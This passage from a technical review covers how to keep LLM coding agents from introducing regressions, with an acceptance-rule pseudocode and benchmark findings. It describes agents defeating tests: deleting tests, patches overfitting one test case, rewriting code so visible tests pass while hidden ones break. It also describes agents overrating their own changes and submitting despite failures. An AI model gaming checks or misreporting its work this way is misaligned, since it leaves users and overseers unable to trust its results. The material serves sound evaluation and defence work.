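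The follow-up used 25 tasks, a different model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and a different agent framework. With TDAD, the agent submitted 17 patches instead of 10 and solved 8 tasks instead of 6. It broke no pass-to-pass tests with or without the tool, so this experiment provides no evidence about regressions. The gain in solved tasks is also uncertain, because the agent solved four tasks only with TDAD and two only without it. Alonso and colleagues think the map helped the agent navigate the code. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a difference between runs with and without tests may come from a clearer target, a choice among more candidates or a revision after a failure.

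Between the two experiments, Alonso and colleagues seem to have had another agent tune TDAD. The agent proposed 15 changes, and they kept 4. The most useful one shortened the instructions from 107 lines to 20, after which the share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 50%. They say this evaluation used ten tasks, but 12% is not a possible score on ten tasks, so the two percentages probably come from different sets of tasks.

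### Dependencies that a map misses

TDAD reads source code, so it cannot follow connections that exist only while the program runs. For example, one function may trigger an event that another handles, although neither calls the other by name.

*Caprese* (2026) presents a tool that finds such connections in JavaScript programs by recording what happens during the tests. It links functions that call each other, exchange events or read and write the same data. Each link points the way a change spreads, so if `load_rows` calls `parse_price`, the link runs from `parse_price` to `load_rows`. The tool follows these links from the changed functions and lists the nearest functions first. It cannot find dependencies that no test exercises, such as the price module's averaging of a file with a malformed line.

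Tracing dependencies also misses many tests that do exist. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 314 changes from ten Java projects and identified the tests that developers had updated to match. Even an exhaustive search of the code's structural dependencies found only 66% of the affected tests. These were intended changes, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many regressions a dependency map would miss. Still, it is a good reason to use the map to decide which tests to run first, and to run the rest before accepting the patch.

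### A rule for accepting a patch

The following rule puts these checks in order. The target tests are the tests for the reported bug, and the specification is whatever states the intended behaviour, such as the bug report or the project's documentation.

```
protected = tests that pass on the original code
best = original code

repeat up to 4 times:
    candidate = best with the model's edit
    broken = protected tests at risk that now fail
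    if broken is empty:
        broken = protected tests in the full suite that now fail
    changes = interface changes that could break a caller

    if anything in broken or changes is not required by the specification:
        show it to the model and start the next round from best
    else if candidate passes more target tests than best:
        best = candidate
        update protected: add tests that now pass,
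                          drop tests the specification made obsolete
        if every target test passes: stop

if best differs from the original code: submit best
else: report that no acceptable repair was found
```

The comparison with `protected` must treat a missing test as a failure, or the model could pass by deleting the test. A script, not the model, should run the tests on a clean copy of the code. Tao and colleagues did this in *ExecCritic*, which reset the code before each check and did not count a test as passed if an error stopped it from running.

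For the interface comparison, Ferdous and colleagues mention AexPy, an existing tool that detects breaking changes in Python. Changes to the exceptions a function raises are harder to find from the source code, so the script can also call the old and new versions of the function with the same inputs and compare the results.

For the price module, the rule starts with nine protected tests and one target test. If the model makes `parse_price` return `None` for malformed text, the comma test passes but two protected tests fail. Nothing in the specification requires those failures, so the script discards the edit. In the next failure report, the script can include the fact that both tests passed before the edit to `parse_price`, which was missing from the earlier report about a `TypeError` in `cart_total`. The model starts again from the original code, so it has no error in `cart_total` to suppress.

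The one-line fix passes the comma test and keeps all nine protected tests passing, so the script accepts it and stops. The table adds three patches that defeat the tests.

| Patch | Protected tests broken | Names and parameters | Old and new results for "n/a" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the comma before converting | None | Same | Same | Yes, if commas separate thousands |
| Return `None` for malformed text | Two | Same | Different | No |
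| Return `None` and make `cart_total` count it as zero, in one edit | None | Same | Different | No |
| Return 0.0 for malformed text | None | Same | Different | No |
| Handle only the exact text "1,200" | None | Same | Same | No |

If the script checked only tests and signatures, it would accept all of these patches except the second. The third patch makes the same two edits as the misdirected repair, but makes them together, so no test fails in between. Comparing results for "n/a" catches the third and fourth patches. No check in the table catches the last patch, which overfits the comma test, and catching it requires a better target test.

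When tests are generated automatically to fill the gaps, it matters which version of the code they come from. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports an experiment that injected 60,780 faults into 145 pull requests and had language models write regression tests for the faulty code. The tests enforced 8.4–16.9% of the faults, meaning that they required the wrong behaviour, and they enforced faults more often than they revealed them. In the price module, a generator run after the 0.0 repair might write a test expecting 0.0 for "n/a", and the rule would then reject the correct repair. Tests of existing behaviour should therefore come from the code as it was before the edit, although even those can preserve an older bug.

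### Why the model should not judge its own patch

The rule returns to the best earlier version, so it needs a reliable way to tell which version is best. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested three ways to do this in a small pilot, using an open-ended task with simulated users rather than code repair. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured outcome stayed the same or got worse.

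A loop that relied on the agent's verdict accepted every change and ended 19% below the best state it had reached. When a separate model judged the changes after reading them and the full text, 44% of those it accepted had made the outcome worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. A loop that used the measured outcome did better. Showing the agent the measurements, rather than only telling it whether its change had been accepted, made little difference (average outcomes of 113.0 and 110.0), so the benefit seems to come mainly from keeping the right version.

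Model reviewers had a similar problem with code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten recent models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong. The lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The strict reviewers, all of them GPT models, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

### How well current agents' own checks work

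*BOBA* also provides some of the most recent evidence on how often current agents cause regressions when they are free to run tests. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each worked through chains of 20 requests, with a new conversation for each request. The requests were general development changes, not only repairs. Opus 5.5 broke at least one passing test in 23% of its attempts at a chain, and Kimi K3 did so in 43%, with the other models in between.

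The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Even so, 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. In a separate sample from five models, agents ran the repository's own test suite before 85% of the wrong submissions and 80% of the correct ones.

These results do not mean that running the suite is useless, because the suite that the agent could run usually did not contain the test that would have caught the mistake. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where a request broke a protected test, the broken tests included hidden tests for earlier requests in the same chain. In only 126 cases, all the broken tests came from the original repository.

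In one chain, for example, GPT-5.6 added three decorators to the command-line library cleo. Decorators here are short annotations that register a function as a command. Two of them worked when used alone. The next request was to let all three be combined. In a new conversation, the model checked the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It found that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit, concluded that nobody relied on them yet, and redesigned them. All 41 visible application tests passed, but two hidden tests for the previous request failed because the decorators no longer worked alone.

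If the agent had added tests for the first request to the repository, the suite could have caught this. For the same reason, the acceptance rule adds newly passing tests to the protected set, and an agent should keep the tests it writes for each repair.

In at least 43 of the 300 sampled wrong submissions, the agent's own test output named a test that also failed in the hidden grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. A script that rejects patches causing new test failures would have blocked the submissions in which that test had passed before the edit.

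Telling agents that a request had failed and then giving them one repair round helped them complete more chains, but it also led to more regressions. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Chains completed: no check | With check | Chains with a regression: no check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
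| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

When the message also named the failing tests, completion and regressions both rose for all ten models. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round instead of 16.8%, but it broke a protected test in 12.0% of rounds instead of 7.2%. Naming the tests was still the better choice, because it gave about 3.7 repairs for each round that broke a protected test, compared with 2.3 when the tests weren't named.

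The researchers kept every repair, including those that broke protected tests. A script with access to the same tests could have applied the acceptance rule and discarded the harmful repairs. That should preserve much of the gain with fewer regressions, but they did not try it.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. With the bare message repeated each round, GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its mistakes after one round, 47.6% after four and 53.9% after eight. A limit of about four rounds therefore seems reasonable, though the best number will vary with the model and the task.

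### Slow and unreliable tests

Running tests takes time, and agents often run them more than they need to. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks. They also compared agents that could run code freely with agents that could not run the project's code. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, the ban lowered the share of tasks solved by only 1.25 percentage points on average, a difference that chance could explain. Under the ban, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long.

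This is evidence against running tests out of habit, but it is weaker evidence about whether a final check helps. The agents chose their own tests, and 81–100% of the failed patches from the two commercial agents had passed the checks those agents ran. The results also don't separate regressions from unfinished repairs.

Repeating a run on unchanged code is easier to avoid. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found such repeats in 50–83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and they accounted for up to 5.4% of a task's cost. Common causes were cut-off output and uncertainty about how to run the project's tests. A script that stores the full result for each version of the code would remove much of this waste.

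A final check can be quick and inexpensive in a small project. In *BOBA*, the median hidden check took 16–17 seconds and cost about $0.001 in computing time, while the models cost roughly $9–22 per chain. These figures exclude the work of writing the tests and preparing an environment to run them. If the full suite takes hours, an agent could run the tests at risk after every edit and the full suite only on a patch it is ready to submit.

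Random test failures are another problem for large suites. If each of 2,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of failing at random, the chance of at least one such failure in a run is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so the rule would reject most good patches. Rerunning each failed test once, and counting only those that fail twice, cuts the chance of a false rejection to about 0.2% if the failures are independent. They may not be, for example when a network connection is down for an hour. Random failures were rare in *BOBA*, where only 60 of the 4,787 requests with a new failure had a failing test that passed on a rerun.

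The researchers also measured the harm from false alarms by telling agents that correct work had failed. In one set of runs, the agent stayed in the conversation where it had written the code, and a chain of requests counted as complete only if every one passed.

| Model | No check | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
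| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm here, because fewer than 2% of the needless repairs broke anything. They did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation. With 10% of its correct work rejected, Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 9.5% of the needless repairs, and the share of its chains with a regression rose from 28% to 41%. An agent that no longer has the reasoning behind the code seems more likely to damage it while looking for a fault that isn't there.

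### Tests that should change

Sometimes a correct patch has to break an old test. If the price module had a test requiring `parse_price("1,200")` to raise `ValueError`, a repair that made the function accept commas would fail that test. The rule allows such a failure only when the specification requires it, and someone has to judge whether it does.

Agents are not yet good at finding the tests that a change affects. Shang and colleagues gave developers' code changes to seven combinations of agent and model and asked each to update the tests. They scored each combination's choice of tests using F1, which is high only if the agent finds most of the affected tests and selects few others. All seven scored between 45.7% and 49.4%.

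Tests that still passed but no longer checked the new behaviour were the hardest to find, with an average F1 of about 36%, because the agents mostly relied on test failures. For example, a change to the Java library jsoup affected how it placed line breaks. One test removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it passed with both the old and the new code.

An outdated test can also lead an agent to damage correct code. In another *BOBA* chain, an earlier request had changed how the library lkml writes names, but two tests in the repository still expected the old format. Claude Fable 5 had to add an unrelated function. It ran the suite, saw the two failures and confirmed that they predated its edit. It then restored the old format so that all 87 visible tests would pass, which broke two hidden tests for the earlier requests.

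The acceptance rule would not have prevented this. The outdated tests were already failing, so they were not in the protected set, and no visible test covered the new format. Comparing old and new results could have exposed the change as unrequested.

### The price of refusing good repairs

A rule that enforces strict tests can also reject useful patches that meet the specification. *BOBA* used a language model to rerun suspicious failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

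The break-even calculation for repair rounds shows when that is worth it. Let *s* be the share of damaging rounds that the rule rejects, and *q* the share of successful repairs that it rejects by mistake. A rejected round leaves the program as it was, so the repair rate *a* becomes (1 − *q*)*a* and the damage rate *b* becomes (1 − *s*)*b*. The break-even point is then

*p*\* = (1 − *q*)*a* / ((1 − *q*)*a* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

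In Alexander's data science projects, the repair rate was 44% and the damage rate 12%, which put the break-even point at 78%. A rule that prevented half of the damage but rejected one good repair in ten would raise the break-even point to about 87%. If the rule prevented half of the damage but also rejected half of the good repairs, the break-even point would stay at 78%, and the loop would only take longer to reach it.

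The rule therefore raises the break-even point only if *s* is larger than *q*. For the ten model reviewers in *BOBA*, the share of wrong code rejected exceeded the share of correct code rejected by at most 15 percentage points. Tests that passed reliably before the edit should have a much lower *q*, because a correct repair seldom breaks them. Their weakness is *s*, which depends on how much of the old behaviour they cover.
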